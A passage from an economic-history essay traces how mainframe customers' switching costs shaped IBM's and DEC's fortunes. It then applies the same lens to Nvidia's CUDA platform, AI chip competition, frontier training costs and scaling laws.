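The surveys did not record how complicated a site's work was, so Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred it from the software. A site that mostly ran scientific calculations had technically skilled users, and its computer had few links to office routine. A site with large databases and communications programs on a powerful machine probably had hundreds of clerks whose jobs depended on it. Bresnahan and Greenstein used a statistical model to predict purchases from the software, the age and power of the machines and employment in the site's industry, then measured how far each relationship had changed between the periods.

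Raising the scientific share of a site's software from zero to half cut its predicted purchases by about 6 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, adjusted for falling prices) relative to other sites. That is most of the average expansion in the later period, which was a little over 8 MIPS among sites that expanded. However, few scientific sites still had mainframes, and most of the total fall came from the large middle group of ordinary business sites. Business sites with the largest databases and communications systems kept buying.

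This pattern explains why IBM did not cut prices faster at first. Suppose five sites would pay $5 million, $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million for an upgrade, and IBM charges $2 million and sells four. If all five can use a server that does the same job for $1.5 million, IBM must match that price or lose every sale. If only the two sites willing to pay least can use the server, IBM still sells three upgrades and has no reason to charge less. The study's estimates resembled the second case, which is consistent with mainframe prices for a given performance continuing to fall at about the old rate.

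### What the study says about lock-in

If IBM software tied sites to IBM, sites with a lot of it should have kept buying mainframes while others held off. The estimates mostly showed the opposite, though they were weak. Sites that had written their own programs also held off more, which counts against the popular complaint that computer departments were blocking change to protect their jobs. The one exception was that sites using communications software from the mainframe's maker kept buying. The estimated effect was large enough to matter but was not statistically significant.

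Bresnahan and Greenstein tested for lock-in in a narrow sense, whether closeness to one vendor held customers back, and found little sign of it. In earlier work, however, they had estimated that demand had to fall about four times as far before a site cut its capacity as it had to rise before the site expanded, which implies that about four fifths of a project's cost cannot be recovered. Programming and installation made up perhaps a third of the cost. They attributed the rest to disruption, as staff learned new procedures and managers redesigned jobs. These switching costs were large, but a customer would have paid most of them whichever maker it moved to.

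The comparison also cannot detect lock-in unless some sites were more tied to their vendor than others. More than 80% of the sites used IBM's architecture. If nearly all of those were about equally tied to IBM, the study would have missed the lock-in because it would have found no difference between them.

Bresnahan and Greenstein note other limits of their study. Their data stop in 1991, before many sites had switched, and don't measure what buyers expected. Sites with a lot of IBM software may have held off because they expected IBM to sell them a compatible client/server system later. The study covers only mainframes, so it cannot show whether superminis lost sales in the same way. Many of the individual estimates are too imprecise to rely on alone, so the case for reorganisation costs depends mainly on the contrast between scientific sites and those with very large databases.

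### Who had switched by 1994

Bresnahan and Greenstein's follow-up paper, *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), traced 12,545 establishments that had a mainframe in 1989. By the end of 1994, 60% of them (7,515) had added workstations or minicomputers that might be working as servers. Under a stricter definition that required evidence from the software, 42% (5,316) had done so. Only 15% (1,857) had removed their last mainframe, though the true share may be somewhat higher because 2,549 establishments dropped out of the survey.

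Total mainframe capacity at these sites was still growing in 1994, but more slowly. Companies typically put new applications on servers and left the old ones where they were, which saved them an expensive mainframe upgrade.

Sites with close ties to their mainframe's maker started migrating later, which partly supports the lock-in theory, but they did not take longer to finish. The software most associated with a late finish came from independent firms that wrote for only one kind of mainframe. IBM eventually rewrote its main products for other platforms because the market was large, while a small firm with a few dozen customers often could not afford to.

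Complicated work also delayed the switch. Among sites with large databases and many connected users, having more home-made software, by a typical margin, lengthened the expected wait before the first server by 10 to 15%. Engineering firms and oil companies moved early, while banks, insurers and state governments moved late, though they perhaps had the most to gain in the end. Bresnahan and Greenstein call the users' share of the work "co-invention" because each organisation had to invent its own way of using the new system.

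The finding about finishing is less reliable because it comes from the minority of sites that had finished within five years, which were presumably the easier cases. A bank still running its mainframe thirty years later would have counted in 1994 as not yet finished.

### The decline of DEC

DEC had grown by selling to engineers and scientists, the customers who found it easiest to leave. They wrote much of their own software, increasingly in C and for Unix. From the early 1980s, Sun and others offered them workstations built from standard microprocessors. A laboratory that moved its programs from a VAX to a Sun had to recompile and correct them, but it did not have to retrain departments such as billing. DEC's newer business customers were more closely tied to its computers, but many had built their systems on Oracle or Ingres databases, which also ran on other makers' machines.

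In 1989 DEC announced the VAX 9000, an expensive mainframe-class machine that sold poorly. DEC also had its own microprocessors, and in 1992 it introduced a very fast one, the Alpha. The Alpha did not run VAX instructions directly, so customers had to recompile their programs or put them through a translator. This gave them an opportunity to consider other suppliers, as IBM's 1400-series customers had done when they faced System/360. DEC lost $2.8 billion in its 1992 financial year, and Ken Olsen, who had run the company since 1957, left. Compaq bought DEC in 1998 for $9.6 billion.

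Other minicomputer makers fared no better. Wang filed for bankruptcy in 1992, Prime stopped making computers around the same time, and the storage company EMC bought Data General in 1999. Hewlett-Packard survived by moving its machines to its own microprocessors early, selling them as Unix servers, and building a large business in printers and personal computers.

By the early 1990s a server built around one or a few microprocessors could serve as many people as a minicomputer and cost less. Minicomputer makers that had spread the cost of designing processors and operating systems over tens of thousands of machines now competed with firms that bought both from suppliers that sold millions.

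### Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School built a general theory partly on these events. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) argues that good companies fail because they listen to their best customers. A disruptive product starts out worse by the measures those customers care about, but it is cheaper, smaller or simpler and sells to people the leading firms neglect. The leading firms see low profits and little demand from their own customers, so they stay out of the new market. The product then improves faster than customers' needs grow, and by the time it is good enough for the main market, the newcomers are too far ahead to catch.

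DEC, one of Christensen's main examples, launched four lines of personal computers between 1983 and 1995 and withdrew each time. Christensen argues that they failed because DEC ran them within an organization whose costs suited minicomputers. In a hypothetical example where overheads take 40% of sales, a $100,000 minicomputer that costs $50,000 to build makes a profit of $10,000. Fifty personal computers sold at $2,000 each also bring in $100,000 but cost $80,000 to build, so the company loses $20,000. A manager therefore has a financial reason to give the best engineers to the minicomputer.

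This explains DEC's behaviour well, but it is less clear that behaving differently would have saved the company. IBM did what the theory recommends. It set up a small separate unit in Florida, entered the personal computer market early and created the standard. It still lost control of that standard to Intel and Microsoft, and in 2005 it sold its personal computer business to Lenovo. If the profits were going to the makers of the processor and the operating system, success in personal computers might only have made DEC another assembler with thin margins.

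Christensen's theory of disruption fits mainframes less well. He presents minicomputers as a disruptive technology that IBM missed by years, but mainframes kept selling for as long as minicomputers did. If client/server computing had disrupted the mainframe by starting with undemanding uses and improving, the smallest and least demanding sites should have switched first and the largest last. The 1996 study found that size had no clear effect on the order. The complexity of a site's work predicted it much better, and faster chips do not simplify work such as a bank's procedures.

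Other critics doubt the evidence for the theory in general. The historian Jill Lepore argued in her New Yorker article *The Disruption Machine* (2014) that Christensen had handpicked his cases and that some of the firms he counted as losers did well for years afterwards. King and Baatartogtokh, in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), asked 79 industry experts whether four parts of the theory held in 77 cases from Christensen's books: that the leading firms were steadily improving their products, that the products had come to exceed what customers needed, that the firms could have responded to the disruption, and that they suffered because of it. All four held in only seven cases, or 9%.

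In *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Christensen and two colleagues replied to critics that disruption is a process that may take decades and need not destroy the older business. The mainframe's survival is consistent with that version of the theory, but the theory then does little to predict who will survive. For computers, the idea of indirect entry explains more with fewer assumptions. It holds that customers' own investments protect the incumbent, and those investments differed greatly between a laboratory and a bank.

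### Why the mainframe survived

IBM nearly failed, as DEC did, and lost about $8 billion in 1993. Its mainframes used bipolar circuits, which were fast but expensive and ran so hot that the largest models needed water cooling. Microprocessors used CMOS circuits, which were slower at first but much cheaper, cooler and easier to pack onto one chip. In 1994 IBM began to sell mainframes with CMOS processors. The first ones were slower than the bipolar machines, so customers with heavy workloads had to link several together. The CMOS mainframes did not catch up until about 1998.

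IBM cut prices too. Louis Gerstner, who became chief executive in April 1993, recalled in *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?* (2002) that a unit of mainframe processing cost $63,000 that month and less than $2,500 seven years later. He blamed the lost sales largely on Hitachi, Fujitsu and Amdahl, whose compatible mainframes were much cheaper than IBM's. So IBM did not hold its prices for long, although the 1994 study had argued from data up to 1991 that it could.

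IBM's new chips ran the old programs, so an insurer with thousands of COBOL programs could get much of the saving that microprocessors offered by buying another IBM machine, without rewriting anything or retraining its clerks. DEC also changed to a better chip, but the change broke compatibility, and DEC had fewer customers whose work was so hard to move.

Two other product lines support this explanation. IBM's AS/400 survived the decline of the minicomputer because its customers did not want to replace their business programs. In 1995 IBM switched it to new microprocessors, and most of those programs moved with it. Unisys, which inherited the Burroughs and Univac mainframes, kept both lines going by running their software on Intel processors instead of its own.

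Few mainframe makers survived, though. Honeywell, Control Data and Amdahl all left the business, and IBM now has most of the market. Most customers who could leave cheaply have also gone, and those who remain tend to have the largest workloads and the oldest programs.

IBM introduced its current mainframe generation, the z17, in 2025, according to CRN Asia's *IBM*. Sales rise steeply when a new model arrives and fall once the keenest customers have bought it. Mainframe revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 59% higher than a year earlier at constant exchange rates, according to Futurum Group's *IBM Q3 FY 2025*. It slumped in the second quarter of 2026, according to Wheatley's (2026) *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back from Q2 mainframe slump*. IBM (2026) then announced a fall of 20% for the third quarter, or 19% at constant exchange rates.

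After the two third-quarter changes, mainframe revenue is still nearly 30% above its level of two years before, so the 2026 fall mostly reflects the comparison with an unusually good launch. Mainframe sales are modest for a company of IBM's size. IBM's whole infrastructure division, which also sells storage, other servers and maintenance, took in $3.7 billion of the quarter's $17.1 billion. Revenue from transaction processing software, most of which runs on mainframes, rose by 9% in the same quarter, as customers kept paying for the programs between hardware purchases.

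## Nvidia GPUs and CUDA: the platform of machine learning

Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of today's machine learning, reached that market much as DEC had reached business computing, with a product that other customers, mostly video game players, had already paid for. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of points on a screen many times a second. Each point can be calculated almost independently of the others, so a GPU can work on thousands at once.

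Neural networks, the models behind chatbots and image recognition, need similar arithmetic. A network consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. An ordinary central processor (CPU) can follow any kind of instruction but only a few at a time, and moving numbers to and from memory slows it down. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, compares two systems that learned to recognise cats. Google used 16,000 CPU cores for the first in 2012, and a year later another team did the same task with a small number of GPUs.

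### How game chips came to train neural networks

Researchers tried neural networks on GPUs before CUDA existed (Hooker cites papers from 2004 and 2006). At the time, GPUs accepted only graphics commands, so a programmer had to store the weights as an image and multiply them by blending that image with another. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a version of C. It was free and ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a graduate student with a few hundred dollars could experiment with it.

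In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming cards in under a week. It won a photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Other groups copied the method, and most bought the same kind of hardware. In 2014 Nvidia added cuDNN, a library of ready-made neural-network operations.

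Earlier neural-network chips had no other market. Hooker describes several from the 1990s that soon disappeared because demand was too low to cover the cost of custom chips. Nvidia covered that cost by selling GPUs to gamers, which fits Bresnahan and Yin's conditions for indirect entry.

### Which layers tie a user to Nvidia

Most researchers never write CUDA code themselves. They write Python programs that use a framework, a library of operations for building and training networks. The main frameworks are PyTorch, which was developed at Facebook, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX.

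A researcher can multiply two large tables of numbers with one line of PyTorch. If the tables are on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch calls one of Nvidia's CUDA libraries, which Nvidia's engineers have tuned for that model of chip. If they are on a GPU from AMD (Advanced Micro Devices, the second-largest GPU maker), PyTorch runs the same line by calling AMD's library.

| Layer | Example | On another maker's chip |
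|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own program | A training script in Python | Mostly runs, apart from any hand-written CUDA |
| Framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Runs if someone has supplied each operation for that chip |
| Libraries | cuDNN; NCCL, which moves data between GPUs | Do not run, so the chip's maker must write equivalents |
| Hand-written CUDA | A new operation that no library contains | Someone must translate and retune it |

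According to *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026), a firm that builds its AI products on CUDA ties its entire codebase to Nvidia. This is true of a firm that writes directly in CUDA, but a PyTorch user's dependence lies one or two software layers further down and varies with how well another company has replaced those layers. AMD's software, ROCm, imitates CUDA so closely that a conversion tool can translate much of the code by renaming commands. AMD has to wait for Nvidia's next feature and then match it, as Amdahl did with its copies of IBM mainframes.

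Researchers with new ideas depend on CUDA most. If no framework contains the operation they need, they must either build it from existing operations, which may run slowly, or write it in CUDA. FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central calculation in language models, began in 2022 as CUDA code, and users of other chips had to wait for someone to rewrite it for their hardware.

### The hardware lottery

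Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. An idea can also lose because the hardware it needs is not available. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered his main ideas a century later, when electronics made them practical.

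Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with the type of network that AlexNet later used. Yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. CPUs were too slow at the arithmetic, and most of the specialised AI computers of the 1980s favoured LISP and Prolog, two languages suited to logical rules. AI students learned those languages, which made rule-based systems easier to build and neural networks harder.

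As a present-day example, Hooker cites capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images that two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, discussed in 2019. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, whose designers had concentrated on multiplying tables of numbers. By the estimate Hooker cites, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to produce, and it pays off only if people still want it more than three years later. Chip makers therefore choose operations that are already in wide commercial use.

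The argument is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with different hardware, as Hooker concedes. Capsule networks may have failed because GPUs ran them slowly or because they were not very good, and either would explain why few people used them. Hardware may not fully explain the history of neural networks either, since AlexNet needed over a million labelled photographs as well as GPUs, and no such collection existed before 2009. Faster chips in 1995 would probably have helped, but it is unclear by how much.

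Research also influences hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can direct hardware design by writing software for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates a market for them. Number formats are a good example of research changing hardware. After researchers found that networks work well with less precise numbers, chip makers added circuits for them, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. But this change made existing networks cheaper, so every large customer wanted it. Hooker is mainly concerned with ideas that only a few people are pursuing, which have no such customers.

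*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats the hardware lottery as both helpful and harmful, since a field with common hardware makes faster progress on the ideas that fit it but neglects others. Its example of a neglected idea is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. The example became weaker in 2025, when the start-up Inception Labs released a commercial text diffusion model that runs on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, Hooker has good evidence that early hardware choices had lasting effects, but much weaker evidence that they left the field with a worse technology than it could have had.

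### How portable the software was in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well the three main frameworks moved between an Nvidia GPU and a TPU (tensor processing unit), the chip Google designed for neural networks. They tested individual functions, because a study of popular programs would have missed the less common operations that new research may need. From each framework they took the 20 functions that appeared most often in a collection of about 22 million Python files, and five random ones from each tenth of the popularity ranking. After exclusions, 63 to 65 functions per framework remained. They ran the frameworks' own tests on both chips and counted a function as failing if any of its tests failed.

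| Framework | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU | Slower on TPU, of those that ran on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The most common cause of failure was that nobody had written the operation for that chip. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of PyTorch's 20 most popular functions failed on the TPU. Of the PyTorch functions that ran, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The largest slowdown was in a function that sorts a list, which took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU.

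The slowdowns probably overstate how much slower real work would be. Each test finished quickly, while a training run repeats the same operations for days. A TPU's software has to prepare a program before running it, and that preparation may take up most of a short test. If preparation takes 900 milliseconds and the operation takes 0.2, one run looks thousands of times slower than on a GPU, but a million runs take about the same time on both. This problem doesn't affect the failure rates, though with 63 functions the 44% could easily be 12 points too high or too low.

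JAX, which Google built with TPUs in mind, ran almost equally well on GPUs and TPUs. The study's finding of poor portability therefore applies mainly to PyTorch and TensorFlow code. A laboratory that had started with JAX could have switched chips in either direction with little trouble. Greenstein similarly found that mainframe customers could lower their future switching costs by insisting on standard languages.

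PyTorch has changed since Mince and colleagues tested it. Version 2.0, from March 2023, can break its roughly 2,000 operations down into about 250 basic ones, so the maker of a new chip has much less code to write. Complete programs also moved well between chips in at least one careful test. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained its OLMo language model twice, on Nvidia GPUs and on AMD GPUs in a Finnish supercomputer, and got nearly identical results. That test shows what a skilled team could do with a conventional model, but Mince and colleagues were asking about unconventional ones, for which their method is still the better test.

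### Nvidia's share and its rivals in 2026

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on what is counted. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and that Nvidia accounted for about half of these chips and over 66% of their computing capacity. Koh reports industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Nvidia's share at about 90%. The higher figures probably leave out most of Google's TPUs, since Google has mainly used them itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the institute's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

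Academic researchers depend on Nvidia even more. For its *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), Air Street Press, which also invests in AI companies, counted the chips that research papers mention. Based on papers published by 1 June, it projects that Nvidia will account for about 91% of mentions in 2026. AMD has 472 mentions, fewer than Apple's 998, and Huawei's Ascend 910 has 213. Large companies seldom publish which chips they use, so the count describes open research better than the whole industry.

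Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice the figure of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making what it sold, was 74.8%. AMD's data-centre revenue was $6.7 billion in the quarter before 虎嗅网's August article. Customers want more AI chips than all the makers together can supply, and a shortage raises prices even when buyers can switch freely, so Nvidia's margin doesn't by itself measure lock-in.

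Nvidia's most important rivals in chips for large models began by making chips for their own use. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs and, according to Epoch AI, held the most AI computing power of any company at the end of 2025 because of them. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic has arranged to use up to a million TPUs and also runs its Claude models on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon has so far rented Trainium to customers through its cloud service. It will start selling the chips directly in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

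AMD sells GPUs to anyone. OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of them. A gigawatt would power roughly half a million of today's chips, along with their cooling and other equipment. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's disclosed contracts, of which 10 are for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD and 10 for a chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. Most of this capacity does not exist yet, and the Broadcom chip has not shipped in quantity.

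Huawei has a market of its own because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Many of its customers can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, so they have to switch from Nvidia whether or not the change is worthwhile. Huawei has trained its Pangu models on its Ascend chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of a newer Ascend chip to run its models, according to Koh, and the two companies will develop programming tools together.

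TSMC makes the chips for nearly all the other designers, including Nvidia, mostly in Taiwan. A customer that moves from Nvidia to AMD therefore gets a second supplier for the design and software but still depends on the same factories.

### AI coding tools and the cost of moving

AI systems that write programs should make it cheaper to leave CUDA, since they are good at translating between similar programming languages. The 2025 project CASS trained models to translate CUDA programs for AMD's chips. The models translated 95% of the test programs correctly, and over 85% of the translations ran about as fast as native code. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then.

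Translation is only part of the cost of switching. In the federal purchases that GAO examined, converting programs made up less than half of the bill, and running old and new machines side by side made up most of the rest. Moving model training to another chip has a similar expense. A translated operation can give slightly wrong numbers without any error message, and the surest check is to train the same model on both chips and compare the results, as the Allen Institute did. For a large model, that means paying for much of the computation twice.

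Small groups may gain the most from these tools, because a university laboratory may have nobody who can rewrite an operation for a new chip, while a large company already employs specialists who can. But the tools also make CUDA easier to write, and there is much more CUDA code to train them on, so Nvidia benefits too.

### Comparison with System/360

| | IBM System/360 | Nvidia and CUDA |
|---|---|---|
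| Compatibility | Programs ran on all models, on System/370 and on close copies such as Amdahl's | CUDA programs run on Nvidia's gaming cards and data-centre chips; framework programs can also run on rivals' chips |
| Who pays to switch | Each customer, for its own programs, records and training | Chip makers and framework developers pay for common operations; users pay for their own CUDA code |
| Buyers | Thousands of organisations, hardly any able to build a mainframe | A few very large companies, most of which design chips, and many small buyers |

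Once AMD has written a fast version of a common machine learning operation, it is available to every PyTorch user, whereas each insurer's billing programs had to be converted separately. If 1,000 laboratories would each spend $100,000 rewriting the same operations, they would spend $100 million altogether. A chip maker that does the work once for $20 million removes that barrier for all of them. The users' switching cost then becomes what Sutton calls an endogenous sunk cost for the seller, which favours rich rivals such as Google and Amazon over start-ups.

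The largest customers can also design their own chips instead of buying from Nvidia. If a chip costs $30,000 and about 75% of that is Nvidia's margin, the buyer pays $22,500 above the cost of making it. Suppose a company could design an equally good chip and its software for $1 billion, and have the chip made for the same cost as Nvidia's. It would recover the $1 billion after about 44,000 chips. Google or Amazon can use several times that many, but a university that needs 100 would save only $2.25 million. The real saving is smaller because the company must pay partners such as Broadcom and may end up with a slower chip.

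Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. IBM never faced customers like these, because a bank could threaten to buy from Honeywell but could not build its own mainframe and offer it to other banks. Hyperscale customers, the operators of the largest data centres, still accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So far they have not replaced Nvidia's chips with their own, but use both.

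Nvidia also controls less of its platform than IBM did, since PyTorch and JAX came from other companies. This resembles the divided leadership of client/server computing, although Nvidia is gaining more control. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website many researchers use to publish and download models.

Small research groups have fewer alternatives to Nvidia. They can rent a TPU or a Trainium chip by the hour, but they can't install one in an office computer as they can a gaming card. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 6,557 mentions in Air Street Press's count of research papers for 2026, about 14 times as many as AMD's chips. A student can write a program on that card and later run it on a large shared machine, such as the Singapore research supercomputer that Koh describes, which has more than 1,500 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia supplies these users with the equivalent of both the PDP-8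 and the mainframe, and the same software runs on both, which DEC and IBM together never offered.

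## The largest training runs: what they cost and why few can pay

A program that runs on a student's gaming card will also run in a large data centre, but the data centre can do vastly more arithmetic. The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a long run, so one H100 would have needed about 40,000 years, and 100,000 of them would have needed about five months. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time.

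### Size and price

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all. It has grown because companies use more and better chips at once and train for longer. Training costs have grown only 3.5-fold a year, mainly because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

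A group with a fixed budget can buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold. The gap widens by a factor of 3.4 every year, or 38 over three years. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by 1.4 times a year and may reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, companies would need even more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate.

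The price of a single run is less certain. In Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is a doubling each year, well short of 3.5 times. Companies may have stopped publishing enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs, or they may have moved money from single runs into other research. The estimates also count only the share of the chips' working life that a run uses, but somebody has to pay for the whole installation first. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

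Companies also pay for the experiments that come before a final run, including the many that fail. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, several times the estimated price of any single run. A company that follows the leaders might be able to skip some of those experiments. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research compute to final runs, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

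OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had the most compute of any AI developers in late 2025. OpenAI may have had a narrow lead, according to Epoch AI. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI 10 to 15%. The rest is spread among many users, none of whom has enough of it in one place for long enough to match the five.

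Training runs of any given size soon become common. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Smaller developers can thus match the previous year's largest runs, but by then the leaders have moved on to larger ones.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public, provides the clearest accounts of what it costs to stay at the frontier. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed about $895.4 billion of future spending commitments in its amended filing of 2 November, mostly for compute and infrastructure.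 *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) gives the timing.

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total | $895.4 billion |
| Expected by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion |
| Due between October 2026 and September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| Anthropic can still cancel, or conditions remain to be met | $213.8 billion |

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments. The amount due in the first year comes to about $17 billion a quarter, compared with the roughly $10 billion that Anthropic spends now. Anthropic's compute spending is already close to $40 billion a year, while the whole System/360 project cost $5 billion over four years, or very roughly $50 billion in today's money.

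These contracts carry a risk that a smaller company could not take. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little its customers use its models, while many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. In return, Anthropic gets a lower price. Its filing describes compute bought on short contracts as significantly more expensive than compute bought for several years, and the company blames the short-contract compute for much of its third-quarter operating loss. Research groups that rent GPUs by the hour also pay higher prices, so large buyers do get more arithmetic per dollar. But this advantage comes from the contract terms and is far smaller than the tenfold gain that Grosch's law predicted.

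### Scaling laws

Developers pay for larger runs because the results are unusually predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its compute, data or number of weights. The error, called the loss, measures how badly a language model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of 3.0.

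*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that the developer chooses the model's size well. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, for example from 3.0 to 2.67.

| Compute | Loss | Equivalent to choosing among |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20.1 equally likely words |
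| 10 | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.89 | 6.6 |

The last row roughly matches the growth in frontier compute since 2020. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

Developers had taken Kaplan's results to mean that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training over 400 models, they concluded that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow together, so that ten times the compute would call for about 3.2 times as much of each. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher with about the same compute.

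Their formula also has a minimum loss, about 1.7 on their data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces only the loss above that minimum, by about 30%. Ten times the compute would lower a model's loss from 2.0 to about 1.91, a cut of only 4%.

Since 2024, developers have also used large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning after the main run. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. Models trained this way reason at length before answering. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. The best models have gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this training.

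Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used over 400,000 GPU-hours to fit the curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and found that as compute increases, success rates rise slowly, then quickly, then level off at a ceiling that depends on the method. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the improvement that comes from letting a model reason for 100 times as long. The company pays for the training once, but it pays for longer reasoning with every answer.

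### Why diminishing returns do not explain concentration

Under Grosch's law, ten times the money bought a hundred times the computing work, though later tests found no such gain by the 1980s. Kaplan's scaling law instead relates the compute used in training to the model's loss. Ten times the money buys about ten times the compute, which lowers the loss by 11%. The first dollars therefore reduce the loss the most, and the last ones reduce it very little. If loss were all that mattered, many modest models would be a better use of the money than one enormous one.

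Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs offers another explanation. In its simple version, (N − 1)²/N = b/2, where N is the number of firms that can survive and b is the power at which cost rises with quality. If buyers value a model in inverse proportion to its loss, the scaling law implies that ten times the spending makes the model 12% more attractive, so b is 20 and there is room for eleven firms. More competitors can survive when returns to spending are poor, because none of them gains much by outspending the others.

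The picture changes if buyers care about a small fall in loss much more than its size suggests.

| Ten times the spending makes a model | b | Room for |
|---|---|---|
| 12% more attractive | 20 | 11 firms |
| 58% more attractive | 5 | 4 firms |
| Twice as attractive | 3.3 | 3 firms |

A market with room for exactly five firms, the number in Epoch AI's late-2025 list, would correspond to a figure of about 43%. This match does not confirm the theory, because nobody has measured the true figure and the formula assumes equal firms that fund themselves from sales. Concentration depends on how much buyers respond to quality and on whether the theory's other conditions hold.

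### Sutton's conditions, one by one

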